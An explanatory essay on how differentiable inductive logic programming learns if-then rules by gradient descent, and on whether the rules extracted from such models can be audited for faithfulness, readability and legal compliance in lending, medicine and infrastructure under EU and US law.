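# Whether rules learned by differentiable inductive logic programming can be audited in high-stakes settings

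## How a logical rule is learned by gradient descent

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning that produces if-then rules from examples. It states the rules in first-order logic, a notation for the properties of things and the relations between them, so one rule can cover every person, loan or machine that meets its conditions. Differentiable ILP learns these rules by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It attaches numerical weights to candidate rules and repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. When training ends, people can read a short logic program from the weights.

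That last step is the method's main appeal. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) introduced the system that much of the later work builds on. They describe a learned logic program as "an explicit symbolic structure that can be inspected, understood, and verified", though a footnote adds that large programs with many helper predicates are harder to read, if still easier than a big table of decimal numbers. Readability matters most where somebody has to answer for a decision. In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026) name health care, finance and policy-making as fields where complex neural networks go unused because they lack explanations. How much an audit in such fields can rely on the learned rules depends a good deal on how training produces them.

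### Facts, rules and what follows from them

A predicate is a named property or relation. The predicate edge(X,Y), for instance, holds when an arrow runs from X to Y in some network. Capital letters are variables, which can stand for anything; lower-case letters are constants, the names of particular things. A predicate applied to constants is a fact, such as edge(a,b). A rule, which logicians also call a clause, has a head and a body, and the head holds whenever every condition in the body holds. Evans and Grefenstette illustrate this with a two-rule program:

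```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Under the first rule, X is connected to Y if an edge runs from X to Y. Under the second, X is connected to Y if an edge runs from X to some Z and Z is connected to Y. The second rule is recursive (it has "connected" on both sides), so the two rules cover routes of any length. The resulting relation is the transitive closure of edge.

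Forward chaining draws conclusions by applying every rule to the known facts, adding whatever follows, and repeating until nothing new appears. Suppose the facts are edge(a,b), edge(b,c) and edge(c,a), which form a loop. The first pass adds connected(a,b), connected(b,c) and connected(c,a). The second adds the two-step routes connected(a,c), connected(b,a) and connected(c,b). The third adds connected(a,a), connected(b,b) and connected(c,c), since each point can reach itself, and the fourth adds nothing. The procedure always stops eventually because the rules are written in Datalog, a restricted logic language that has constants and variables but no functions for building new terms, so a finite set of constants allows only a finite number of facts.

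ILP runs in the opposite direction. Somebody supplies background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and the learner has to find rules which, together with the background, derive every positive example and none of the negative ones. In one of Evans and Grefenstette's illustrations the background describes the natural numbers by zero(0), succ(0,1), succ(1,2) and so on, where succ links each number to the next. The positive examples are even(0), even(2), even(4) and the negative ones even(1), even(3), even(5). This program solves the problem:

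```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← even(Y), succ2(Y,X)
succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

succ2 is an invented predicate, a helper that the learner creates and defines with its own rule. The textbook presentation gives it a descriptive name, but in the runs such helpers are named "pred" or "pred1", and a reader has to work out from the rules that pred(X,Y) means "Y is two more than X".

### Why exact logic was not enough

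Classical ILP systems search for rules in discrete steps. Some generalise from the examples, while others start with a very general rule and narrow it. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists three weaknesses of these older systems: most cannot handle noisy data, they handle invented predicates and recursion poorly, and they search slowly because the space of possible programs is so large.

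In classical ILP, a single wrong label can rule out the correct program, because a solution must derive all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If a clerk enters even(3) among the positives by mistake, the correct program for even numbers no longer counts as a solution, because it fails to derive even(3). Classical ILP also accepts only facts that are true or false, so it cannot represent an image classifier's uncertainty about a handwritten digit, such as a probability of 0.8 that it is a 2 and 0.1 each that it is a 4 or a 5.

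Neural networks tolerate both, but the procedure they learn is hard to read from their weights and often fails outside the range of the training data. Evans and Grefenstette cite a programmer's attempt to teach a standard network the children's game Fizz-Buzz, in which players call out "Fizz" at multiples of three. The network was trained on the numbers from 100 to 1024 and failed on those below 100. Their own system was trained only on the numbers 0 to 6 and, on its successful runs, found rules for multiples of three that hold for every number. They wanted a system that learns by reducing its errors, as networks do, but still returns general rules.

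### From a list of candidate rules to a set of weights

Training begins with a person writing a template for the program. The template names any invented predicates, sets the number T of forward-chaining steps, and assigns two rule templates to each predicate the learner must define. A rule template specifies only how many variables the body may contain beyond those in the head and whether the body may use predicates that themselves have rules. Software then generates every rule that fits, except circular rules, duplicates, and rules whose head contains a variable missing from the body.

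A small version of the connectedness problem shows the scale. Let p play the part of "edge" and q the part of "connected", with four points in a line: p(a,b), p(b,c), p(c,d). The first rule template allows no extra variable and only the given predicate p in the body, and it yields 8 candidate rules. The second allows one extra variable and requires q in the body, and it yields 58. One rule from each list makes a program, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 candidate programs. The right one combines the fourth rule of the first list with the sixteenth of the second:

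```
q(X,Y) ← p(X,Y), p(X,Y)
q(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)
```

(The repeated condition is harmless. Every rule in the system has exactly two conditions, so a one-condition rule repeats itself.)

An established branch of ILP gives each candidate rule an on-off switch and asks a logic solver for a setting that fits the examples. Evans and Grefenstette replaced the switches with continuous weights. Each pair of rules (j,k) for a predicate has a weight $W[j,k]$, which may be any real number, and the softmax function turns the weights into probabilities that add up to one:

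$$w_{jk} = \frac{e^{W[j,k]}}{\sum_{j',k'} e^{W[j',k']}}$$

At the start, the weights are random and the probability is spread across all 464 pairs. If training goes well, nearly all of it ends up on one pair.

Weighting pairs of rules is computationally demanding. Giving each rule its own weight would take only 8 + 58 weights instead of 464. Evans and Grefenstette tried this single-rule design first, but it got stuck on the harder tasks. They explain that when two separate rules define the same predicate, the single-rule design has to merge their results by taking the larger, so the smaller is lost. With pairs, each candidate definition keeps its own result until the final average.

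### One step of inference, in numbers

The software turns each candidate rule into a function on scores. Every possible fact has a score between 0 and 1. Background facts start at 1 and all others at 0, unless a perception network supplies values in between. To apply a rule, the software multiplies the scores of its two conditions, which stands in for "and". If several values of the extra variable lead to the same conclusion, it takes the largest product.

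Evans and Grefenstette work through the rule r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y) with two constants, a and b. To score r(a,b), the variable Z can be a or b:

- With Z = a, the conditions are p(a,a), which scores 1.0, and q(a,b), which scores 0. The product is 0.
- With Z = b, the conditions are p(a,b), which scores 0.9, and q(b,b), which scores 0.8. The product is 0.72.

The rule's score for r(a,b) is the larger value, 0.72. For r(a,a), the two products are 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the score is 0.18.

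Multiplying the two conditions' scores is one of several standard ways to compute "and", and the choice affects learning. Multiplication sends a gradient to both conditions, while taking the smaller score would send one only to the condition with that score. On all but one of the 20 small problems in Evans and Grefenstette's trials, the product succeeded at least as often as each of the two alternatives they tried.

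The results then have to come together. For a pair of rules that jointly define a predicate, a fact gets the larger of the two rules' scores; call it $c_{jk}$. Next comes an average over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities, and finally a merger with the score $a_t$ that the fact already had:

$$b_t = \sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\, c_{jk}, \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + b_t - a_t b_t$$

The second formula is the probabilistic sum, the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. Evans and Grefenstette first used the maximum here but dropped it because it hampered the flow of gradients. The whole step repeats T times, so T limits the length of the reasoning chain the trained model can follow.

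When the input facts are all 0 or 1 and one pair of rules has all the probability, these operations all agree with ordinary logic, and the network does forward chaining. With intermediate values, a score can rise without new evidence. Suppose the rule for r above has all the probability and the scores of p and q stay fixed. Then r(a,b) is 0.72 after one step, 0.92 after two and 0.98 after three, because the formula repeatedly merges the same derivation with itself. Evans and Grefenstette interpret the scores as probabilities. That interpretation is generous for uncertain inputs, because the score depends partly on T, the number of steps.

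### What the gradient changes

Training compares the final scores with the labels. For a fact with score s and label λ (1 for a positive example, 0 for a negative one), the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\left[\lambda \log s + (1-\lambda)\log(1-s)\right]$$

With a score of 0.72, the loss is about 0.33 if the fact is a positive example and 1.27 if it is a negative one. Every operation between the weights and the loss is differentiable, so the software can calculate whether raising each weight would increase or decrease the loss, then adjust the weight to reduce the loss. Evans and Grefenstette ran 6,000 such steps per task, each on a small random sample of the examples. A mislabelled example adds to the loss but does not rule out the correct program.

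Training changes only the weights. The software compiles the list of candidate rules, and the table of which facts can support which conclusions, before training starts, so gradient descent can only select from that list. If the true pattern is missing, training will still settle on whichever listed pair of rules, or blend of pairs, it found to fit the examples best. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own. Their templates are looser than most. Metagol, a classical system they used for comparison, needs the exact arrangement of variables in each rule. They also tried running through templates automatically, starting with the simplest, which removed the manual work but required a massive amount of computation.

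When training has finished, a threshold on the probabilities decides which rules to print. On the connectedness task, with four edges as background, the printed program was the two-rule definition of "connected" given above. In another task the background described royal families by the relations husband, mother, brother and aunt, and there were two positive examples of fatherhood: Louis VII and Philip II, Henry VIII and Elizabeth I. The system returned

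```
father(X,Y) ← husband(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)
```

Unlike a table of network weights, this rule lets a reader see at a glance why it fits dynastic records and that it would fail in a family with a stepfather or unmarried parents.

### The limits of the original system

Memory use is the worst problem. The system stores intermediate results for every possible fact under every pair of rules, and according to the formulas in Evans and Grefenstette's appendix, the total grows roughly with the cube of the number of constants. With three steps of inference, the four-point example above requires about 276,000 numbers, and a version with 100 points would require about 2.8 billion. For this reason, Evans and Grefenstette tested only problems with small training sets and left out larger standard datasets such as Mutagenesis.

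The memory cost also explains why predicates can take at most two arguments. The system cannot represent a relation among three things, such as which patient received which drug on which date, unless somebody first breaks it into two-place relations. Evans and Grefenstette mention a chess-strategy problem that Metagol could solve but their system could not, because of this limit.

Other restrictions affect what a learned rule can express:

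- **No constants.** A rule cannot refer to a particular person or number. This forces the rules to be general (the system is "doomed to generalise", as Evans and Grefenstette put it), but it also means the learner cannot discover a cut-off such as an income of 40,000. Somebody has to supply a predicate like high_income and choose the cut-off beforehand.
- **No negation.** "Has no record of default" must arrive as a ready-made predicate. In a task about graph points with two children, the designers had to supply "is not equal to" as a list of background facts.
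- **Two conditions per rule and two rules per predicate.** In principle nothing is lost, since invented predicates can carry the overflow. A lending rule with three conditions would come out as one condition plus pred1, with the other two conditions in the definition of pred1. The logic is the same, but the reader has an unnamed helper to decipher.

### How later systems represent rules

Researchers still use the original design as a reference point. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, a November 2026 paper, compares its methods with a learner that keeps the rule weights and soft logic of differentiable ILP but drops the templates. Most successors change how the network represents a rule, usually to save memory or remove templates.

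Some systems learn only rules whose conditions form a single path of relations. For example, a company has an office in a country if it has an office in some city and that city is in the country. Neural LP, introduced in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017), turns each relation into a matrix of zeros and ones, so that multiplying matrices amounts to following one relation after another. Such systems run on knowledge bases with hundreds of thousands of facts and attach a confidence to each rule, but they cannot express a rule whose body branches. *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the simplest form of this approach learns two correct three-step rules with no condition in common, it must also learn at least two incorrect ones, each with at least as much confidence as the weaker of the correct pair.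 The DRUM system adds up several sets of path weights so that it can represent the correct rules alone.

Another group does without templates and builds the network itself out of soft "and" and "or" units. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, put the weights on predicates instead of on whole rules, which scales better, and added negation. Neural DNF models, whose name comes from disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "and"s, have one layer of each kind. As Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, set it out, a unit with inputs $x_i$ between −1 (false) and 1 (true) computes

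$$\tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

With δ = 1 and weights of equal size, the output is positive only if every input agrees with the sign of its weight, so it acts as an "and". A negative weight means "not". With δ = −1, one agreeing input is enough, so the output acts as an "or". Baugh and colleagues' method also learns numerical cut-offs during training, so a condition can take the form "this feature exceeds that value". If the weights differ in size, the output follows this logic only approximately, and converting the weights to discrete rules can lose some accuracy.

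*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, May 2026) gives each predicate in each rule three probabilities: that the rule uses it, uses its negation, or leaves it out. It also approximates the minimum and maximum with attention, a weighted average that leans towards the smallest or largest input. This replaces the product, which shrinks quickly when inputs are uncertain. Ten conditions that each score 0.9 have a product of about 0.35 but a minimum of 0.9.

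The remaining systems start from raw data instead of ready-made facts. αILP uses a trained object recogniser to turn an image into facts, searches for promising candidate rules and then learns their weights. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) treats αILP as the standard differentiable ILP baseline for visual scenes. NeurRL, by Gao and colleagues, cuts a time series into short stretches, clusters similar ones, and learns rules about which pattern occurs in which region of the series. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, April 2026) extends the clustering to images with unlabelled objects, in a system called γILP. When no relations are given, γILP can learn rules with placeholder predicates, and the paper uses large language models to describe what the placeholders mean.

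## What an auditor has to establish

A lender that trains one of these systems could decide a loan application with either the trained model, which has continuous rule weights, or the short program extracted from those weights. The two can disagree about the same applicant, so an auditor who receives only the program is missing part of the evidence, even if the program is easy to read. Calling the system "auditable" hides this because the word covers at least seven different questions, and a system can satisfy an auditor on some of them but not on others.

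1. Which object makes the decisions? A bank may run the trained model and keep the printed program for its files, or it may switch the network off and run the program. Accuracy figures for one are not evidence about the other.
2. Can a qualified person read the rules and predict their output? A loan officer who nods at a rule but guesses wrongly what it does to the next applicant has not understood it.
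3. Do the rules reproduce the model's decisions? If the network stays in charge, a rule that disagrees with it explains a decision nobody made.
4. Do the rules match the true pattern? Rules and model can agree perfectly on something that holds only in the training data.
5. Do the predicates refer to what their names say? The predicate high_income(X) means whatever cut-off a programmer chose. If an image classifier supplies tumour(X), it means whatever that classifier responds to.
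6. Would retraining give the same rules? Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end in different programs. If one refuses an applicant whom the other accepts, neither is much of a reason.
7. Do the rules meet the law and the operator's policy? An accurate rule may still use a characteristic that a lender must not consider.

Researchers often infer one of these from another. Zhang and colleagues write that the hypotheses ILP learns are inspectable by humans "and therefore provide transparency and comprehensibility". Anyone can inspect a printed rule, but showing that people comprehend it requires testing them. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik make a related point in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*. They write that researchers often claim without justification that extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model, and usually judge the rules by looking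 at them. Looking at a rule can't show whether it matches the model, since a rule that disagrees with the model looks the same on paper as one that agrees.

### Sound, complete and faithful

Whether the rules reproduce the model's decisions has an exact mathematical form. Let D be a dataset, meaning a finite set of facts. Write $T_M(D)$ for the set of facts that the trained model M predicts from D, and $T_R(D)$ for the set that the extracted program R derives from it. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, use these definitions:

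- R is sound for M if $T_R(D) \subseteq T_M(D)$ for every dataset D. The rules never derive a fact that the model does not predict.
- R is complete for M if $T_M(D) \subseteq T_R(D)$ for every dataset D. The rules never miss a fact that the model predicts.
- R is faithful to M if it is both, so that the two sets are equal on every dataset.

Wang and colleagues, a group at the University of Oxford, illustrate the difference with a model that suggests diagnoses. The dataset has five facts. Fever can indicate flu, fever can indicate tuberculosis, Alice has a fever, Alice has been in contact with Bob, and Bob has a diagnosis of flu. From these the model predicts one new fact, diagnose(alice,flu). Now suppose the extracted program contains this rule:

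```
diagnose(X,Y) ← hasSymptom(X,Z), indicativeOf(Z,Y)
```

It derives flu for Alice, as the model does, but it also derives diagnose(alice,tuberculosis) from the fever alone. The model predicted no such thing, so the rule is unsound. A doctor who relied on it would believe that the model diagnoses from symptoms and ignores contacts. The rule that Wang and colleagues offer as the proper explanation has two more conditions:

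```
diagnose(X,Y) ← hasSymptom(X,Z), indicativeOf(Z,Y),
                contact(X,W), diagnose(W,Y)
```

Alice gets the flu diagnosis because she has a symptom of flu and has met someone with flu. The tuberculosis diagnosis no longer follows, because nobody she has met has tuberculosis. An incomplete program would have the opposite fault. It would derive nothing about Alice, leaving the flu diagnosis unexplained.

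The definitions cover every dataset, including the records of future patients. A single dataset can refute soundness, as Alice's does, but establishing it requires a proof about the model, because no number of test cases is enough. The Oxford researchers have such proofs for a few designs, and they have also proved that some models have no faithful program in ordinary Datalog. Tena Cucala and colleagues treat soundness as the minimum requirement for an extracted program and faithfulness as the ideal.

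The number of rounds of rule application also matters. The definitions above compare the model with a single round, but a differentiable ILP model performs a fixed number T of forward-chaining steps, and a logic program normally runs until it derives nothing new. Suppose the two-rule definition of "connected" is applied to five points in a line from a to e, and the model has T = 3. The program derives connected(a,e) on its fourth pass, but the model stops after three and gives that fact a score of 0. The program is therefore unsound with respect to the model, even though its conclusion is correct. An auditor who reads "unsound" as "wrong" will blame the program in such cases for the model's error.

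### Rules that pass one test and fail another

Three invented examples show how far apart the questions can lie. In the first, a lender trains a differentiable ILP model with three steps of inference and refuses any applicant whose score for refuse(X) exceeds 0.5. Training leaves a probability of 0.7 on one candidate definition and 0.3 on another, and the software prints only definitions above 0.5:

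```
refuse(X) ← missed_payment(X), high_debt(X)
```

Anyone can read the printed program, but it omits the definition refuse(X) ← renter(X), new_job(X). An applicant who rents, has just changed jobs and has never missed a payment scores 0.3 after the first step. The model then merges the same derivation with itself, as the original design does, which raises the score to 0.51 after two steps and about 0.66 after three. The lender refuses the loan, and the printed program contains no reason for the refusal. The program is therefore incomplete, although it is sound, since everyone it refuses scores at least 0.7.

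The second example is a hospital that learns which emergency patients can wait:

```
low_risk(X) ← head_injury(X), arrived_at_night(X)
```

If the program and the model agree on every possible dataset, the rule is faithful, but it would still be dangerous. At night, ambulances took the worst head injuries to a larger hospital, so the training records for those hours contain only mild cases. Comparing the program with the model would never reveal this because both make the same mistake, so somebody has to ask how the records came about.

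A water company supplies the third, with a learned rule for pumps that could fail together with their backups:

```
at_risk(X) ← pred1(X,Y), pred2(Y,X)
pred1(X,Y) ← backup(X,Y), backup(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← powered_by(X,Z), powered_by(Y,Z)
```

Substituting the helpers gives the sensible principle that a pump is at risk if it draws power from the same source as its backup. An engineer can work that out in a minute or two because the program has only three lines. A program with sixty such helpers, each defined through others, could be just as correct but too hard for the engineer to understand.

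### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, these include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, safety components in transport, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be built to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and must give the system's tested accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. *Article 14*, in the same text, requires the system to be built so that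 the people who supervise it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

Most of this concerns whether a qualified person can read the rules and predict what they will do. The word "correct" also covers whether the rules match the model, because the instructions are wrong if a provider presents a printed program as the description of a network that makes decisions differently. It covers the meaning of the predicates too, since nobody can interpret an output correctly while misunderstanding its terms. The accuracy figures are evidence about the true pattern only to the extent that the test data resemble the cases the system will meet. Neither article requires a faithful program, or any rules at all.

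These duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If retraining a learned program on fresh data produces different rules, the provider will have to decide whether this is a significant design change that triggers the duties. The regulation does not address that case.

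The amendment also sorts AI systems by technology to define which outside bodies are competent to assess them. It gives separate codes to symbolic AI and machine learning on structured data. A medical device built with differentiable ILP could plausibly fall under either code, depending on whether the manufacturer ships the program or the network.

Under a third provision, *Article 86* in the European Commission's text, anyone who believes a decision based on an Annex III system significantly harms them can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right bears on which object makes the decision, whether its reasons are readable, and whether they are the model's real reasons, since an explanation drawn from an unfaithful program may describe a different decision. The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure,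 which the law firm Steptoe lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that the right may add little in practice, partly because it "lingers in the shadow" of the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the omnibus left it under the general date, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's copy of *Article 113*. A refused borrower may not be able to do much with it today, because the provisions that classify a credit scorer as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for systems already on the market, read literally, also covers Article 86.

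### What American credit law requires

In the United States, the duty to give reasons is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an applicant to state the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Under the regulation, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the age of a car counted against an applicant, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

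This comes close to legally requiring that the stated reasons match the system that decides, for each applicant. A program that covers 95 percent of refusals leaves the lender without a lawful reason for the rest, such as the refusal of the renter with the new job in the first example. The lender also can't give an invented predicate such as "pred1" as a reason in a letter, and has to translate it back into facts about the applicant. The duty to give reasons does not require the rule to be true, though, so a lender can comply by accurately reporting a bad rule.

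The Act also forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and marital status, so an auditor checking whether the rules meet the law has to check for discrimination too. Explicit rules help, since an auditor can search a program for a forbidden predicate in seconds. A proxy, such as a neighbourhood whose residents are mostly of one race, is harder to find because its name doesn't show the connection.

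The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied the duty to algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. In the first, it said that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. In the second, it warned them against ticking the nearest item on a sample form when that was not the actual reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but circulars only interpret existing law, so the duty does not depend on whether the bureau keeps them.

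### Rudin's argument, and what "interpretable" means

Neither legal system specifies whether a decision-maker should explain an opaque model or avoid using one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommended avoiding them in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, Rudin argues, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in one case in ten, and the person reading it usually cannot tell which cases those are.

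Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate when the data are structured and the features meaningful. In one of the paper's examples, a list of three short rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool used in American courts. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, report the opposite impression among a number of experts, who have observed accuracy falling as interpretability rises. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of the kind lenders keep and weaker for scans or sensor readings, where a network has to turn raw data into facts before any rule can apply.

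Under Rudin's distinction, a program learned by differentiable ILP can serve as an interpretable model or as an explanation of an opaque one. If the program is accurate enough by itself, a bank can switch off the network and use the program as an interpretable model. The program is only an explanation when the network still makes the decisions and the bank shows the program to its auditors, however logical it looks. A program that reproduced every decision of the network would remove this difference, and by Rudin's reasoning the bank might as well run it. However, such a program may be far too long for anyone to read.

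The usual objection to Rudin is that "interpretable" has no agreed test. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), pointed out that researchers use the word for several properties, including whether a person can work through the whole model by hand and whether they can understand each part separately. A linear model with thousands of obscure features may have neither property. Ciatto and colleagues call a system interpretable if an expert user can observe it and understand its behaviour, and they note that even decision trees become harder to understand as they grow. Rudin accepts much of this and holds that each field needs its own definition.

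Regulators have not specified what an auditor has to establish. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" degree of transparency and leaves the detail to technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared as of October 2026, and it covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

The objection seriously weakens any claim that a system is interpretable because its output is written in logic. It gives much less support to opaque models, because whether an explanation matches its model has an exact definition, even if readability does not. An auditor can also avoid the term "interpretable" by giving the rules to people who would use them at work and counting how many outputs they predict correctly on cases they have not seen. The engineer at the water company would probably pass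 this test with the three-line program and fail it with the one that has sixty helpers, though both are written in the same logic.

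## Extracting the rules and choosing what to deploy

Every differentiable ILP system produces its logic program by rounding its continuous weights to yes-or-no choices in a final step. The program is most likely to behave differently from the trained model when the weights still have intermediate values at the end of training.

Evans and Grefenstette print every rule whose probability exceeds 0.1, a value they call arbitrary. To measure how undecided the model is, they calculate the entropy of the probabilities:

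$$H = -\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,\ln w_{jk}$$

Entropy is zero when one pair of rules has all the probability and highest when all pairs are equally probable. For the 464 candidate pairs in the small connectedness problem, the maximum is ln 464, or about 6.14. Evans and Grefenstette report that on tasks with clean data, the entropy reaches zero unless training gets stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. Mislabelled examples tend to raise the entropy.

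### Where the threshold and the model disagree

Two constructed examples show how the 0.1 threshold can fail in either direction. Both assume that the model predicts a fact when its score exceeds 0.5, and that each rule belongs to only one pair with any weight, so that the rule and the pair have the same probability. Suppose a pair has probability w and is the only one that supports a certain fact, and that the conditions it needs are background facts with a score of 1. The weighted average for that fact is then w at every step. Because the original system merges this average into the existing score each time, the score after T steps is

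$$1-(1-w)^T$$

In the first example, w is 0.08, so the threshold removes the pair from the printed program. But after nine steps the fact's score is 1 − 0.92⁹ = 0.53, so the model predicts a fact that no printed rule derives. The printed program is therefore incomplete.

In the second example, w is 0.15 and the pair stays in the program. After four steps the score is 1 − 0.85⁴ = 0.48. The program is therefore unsound, because it derives a fact that the model classifies as false. A fifth step would raise the score to 0.56, and the program and model would then agree, with no change to the weights.

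More generally, the pair can lift its fact above 0.5 only if w is greater than 1 − 2^(−1/T). That limit is 0.16 for four steps, 0.11 for six, 0.09 for seven and 0.07 for nine. A threshold of 0.1 therefore suits a model with six or seven steps, and only for facts of this simple kind. Adjusting the threshold to the number of steps would help in some cases but not all. For example, if two pairs with a probability of 0.05 each support the same fact, its value reaches 0.61 after nine steps, although each pair is below the limit of 0.07.

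Neither disagreement arises when the entropy is zero. If one pair has all the probability and the input facts are all 0 or 1, every score is also 0 or 1, so rounding changes nothing. The program can still derive facts that the model doesn't if it runs for more than T steps. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, but this hardly matters in practice, since another pair with a probability of 0.001 would need 693 steps to bring a fact above 0.5.

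Low entropy is not enough, though. If one other pair has all the remaining probability, the entropy is 0.28 in the first example and 0.42 in the second, and both look close to zero compared with the maximum of 6.14. An auditor should therefore ask for the probabilities of the rules that the software did not print. Zimmer and colleagues make a broader criticism of printing high-weight rules. They argue that the weights usually do not concentrate on one candidate, so the printed rules may not generalise.

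### Rounding weights on conditions

Neural DNF models put their weights on single conditions instead of whole rules. The usual way to round them is to choose a threshold τ, set every weight of size τ or less to 0, and set the others to 6 or −6 according to their sign. Six is large enough that tanh(±6) is almost exactly ±1. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) first prune connections that have little or no effect on the network's behaviour. They then apply the threshold, prune again, and write out the remaining connections as rules.

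Thresholding ignores how much each condition matters. In their work on disentangling, Baugh and colleagues give the example of an "and" unit with the weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The formula for such units gives a bias of 6 − 18 = −12. If all five inputs agree with the signs of their weights, the total is 18 − 12 = 6 and the unit's output counts as true. Each input that disagrees lowers the total by twice the size of its weight. One disagreement on a small weight leaves 2, which still counts as true. Two disagreements on small weights leave −2, and one on a large weight leaves −6, both of which count as false.

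As a lending rule, this could require an applicant to have no defaults, no bankruptcy, and at least two of three lesser conditions: not renting, not being new in a job, and having savings. No single list of conditions joined by "and" can express "at least two of three". If τ is below 2, the extracted rule is incomplete because it requires all three lesser conditions and so misses three of the four combinations that the unit accepts. If τ is between 2 and 6, the rule is unsound because it drops all three and so also approves applicants who meet only one or none. No other threshold gives a better rule.

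Disentangling replaces the unit with three rules, each requiring two of the three lesser conditions. Baugh and colleagues prove that for any "and" unit, some set of such rules gives the same answer as the unit on every combination of true and false inputs. The time needed to find that set grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The proof does not cover the "or" units in the next layer, whose inputs may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In one of their examples, two "and" units output −0.52 and 0.54, and the "or" unit that combines them outputs 0.17, which counts as true. Rounding its inputs to −1 and 1 changes the output to −0.70, which counts as false.

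### Training towards discrete weights

Another approach is to train the model so that extraction requires less rounding. ANDRE, the system by Sharifi and colleagues, adds the entropy of each predicate's three probabilities to the training loss. This penalty starts at zero and grows during training, so the model can explore before the penalty pushes it towards one option for each predicate. At extraction, ANDRE puts the most probable option into the rule if the entropy is below a limit, and otherwise leaves the predicate out. Sharifi and colleagues set the limit according to the model's accuracy and the noise in the data, and acknowledge that borderline cases may be sensitive to it.

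The default of leaving a predicate out deserves attention in a safety-critical setting, because a rule with fewer conditions applies to more cases. Consider a constructed example with two predicates:

```
give_drug(X) ← infection(X), not allergic(X)
```

Suppose the model includes infection in the rule with certainty, but for allergy it assigns probabilities of 0.1 to "allergic", 0.6 to "not allergic" and 0.3 to leaving the predicate out. With ANDRE's default settings, the model's score for giving the drug is 0.98 for an infected patient without the allergy and 0.05 for one who has it. The three probabilities have an entropy of 0.90, out of a maximum of 1.10. If extraction drops predicates with entropy above 0.5, it removes the allergy condition, and the printed rule recommends the drug for every infected patient. The entropy penalty makes this less likely, but an auditor should ask for a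 list of the predicates that extraction dropped for high entropy.

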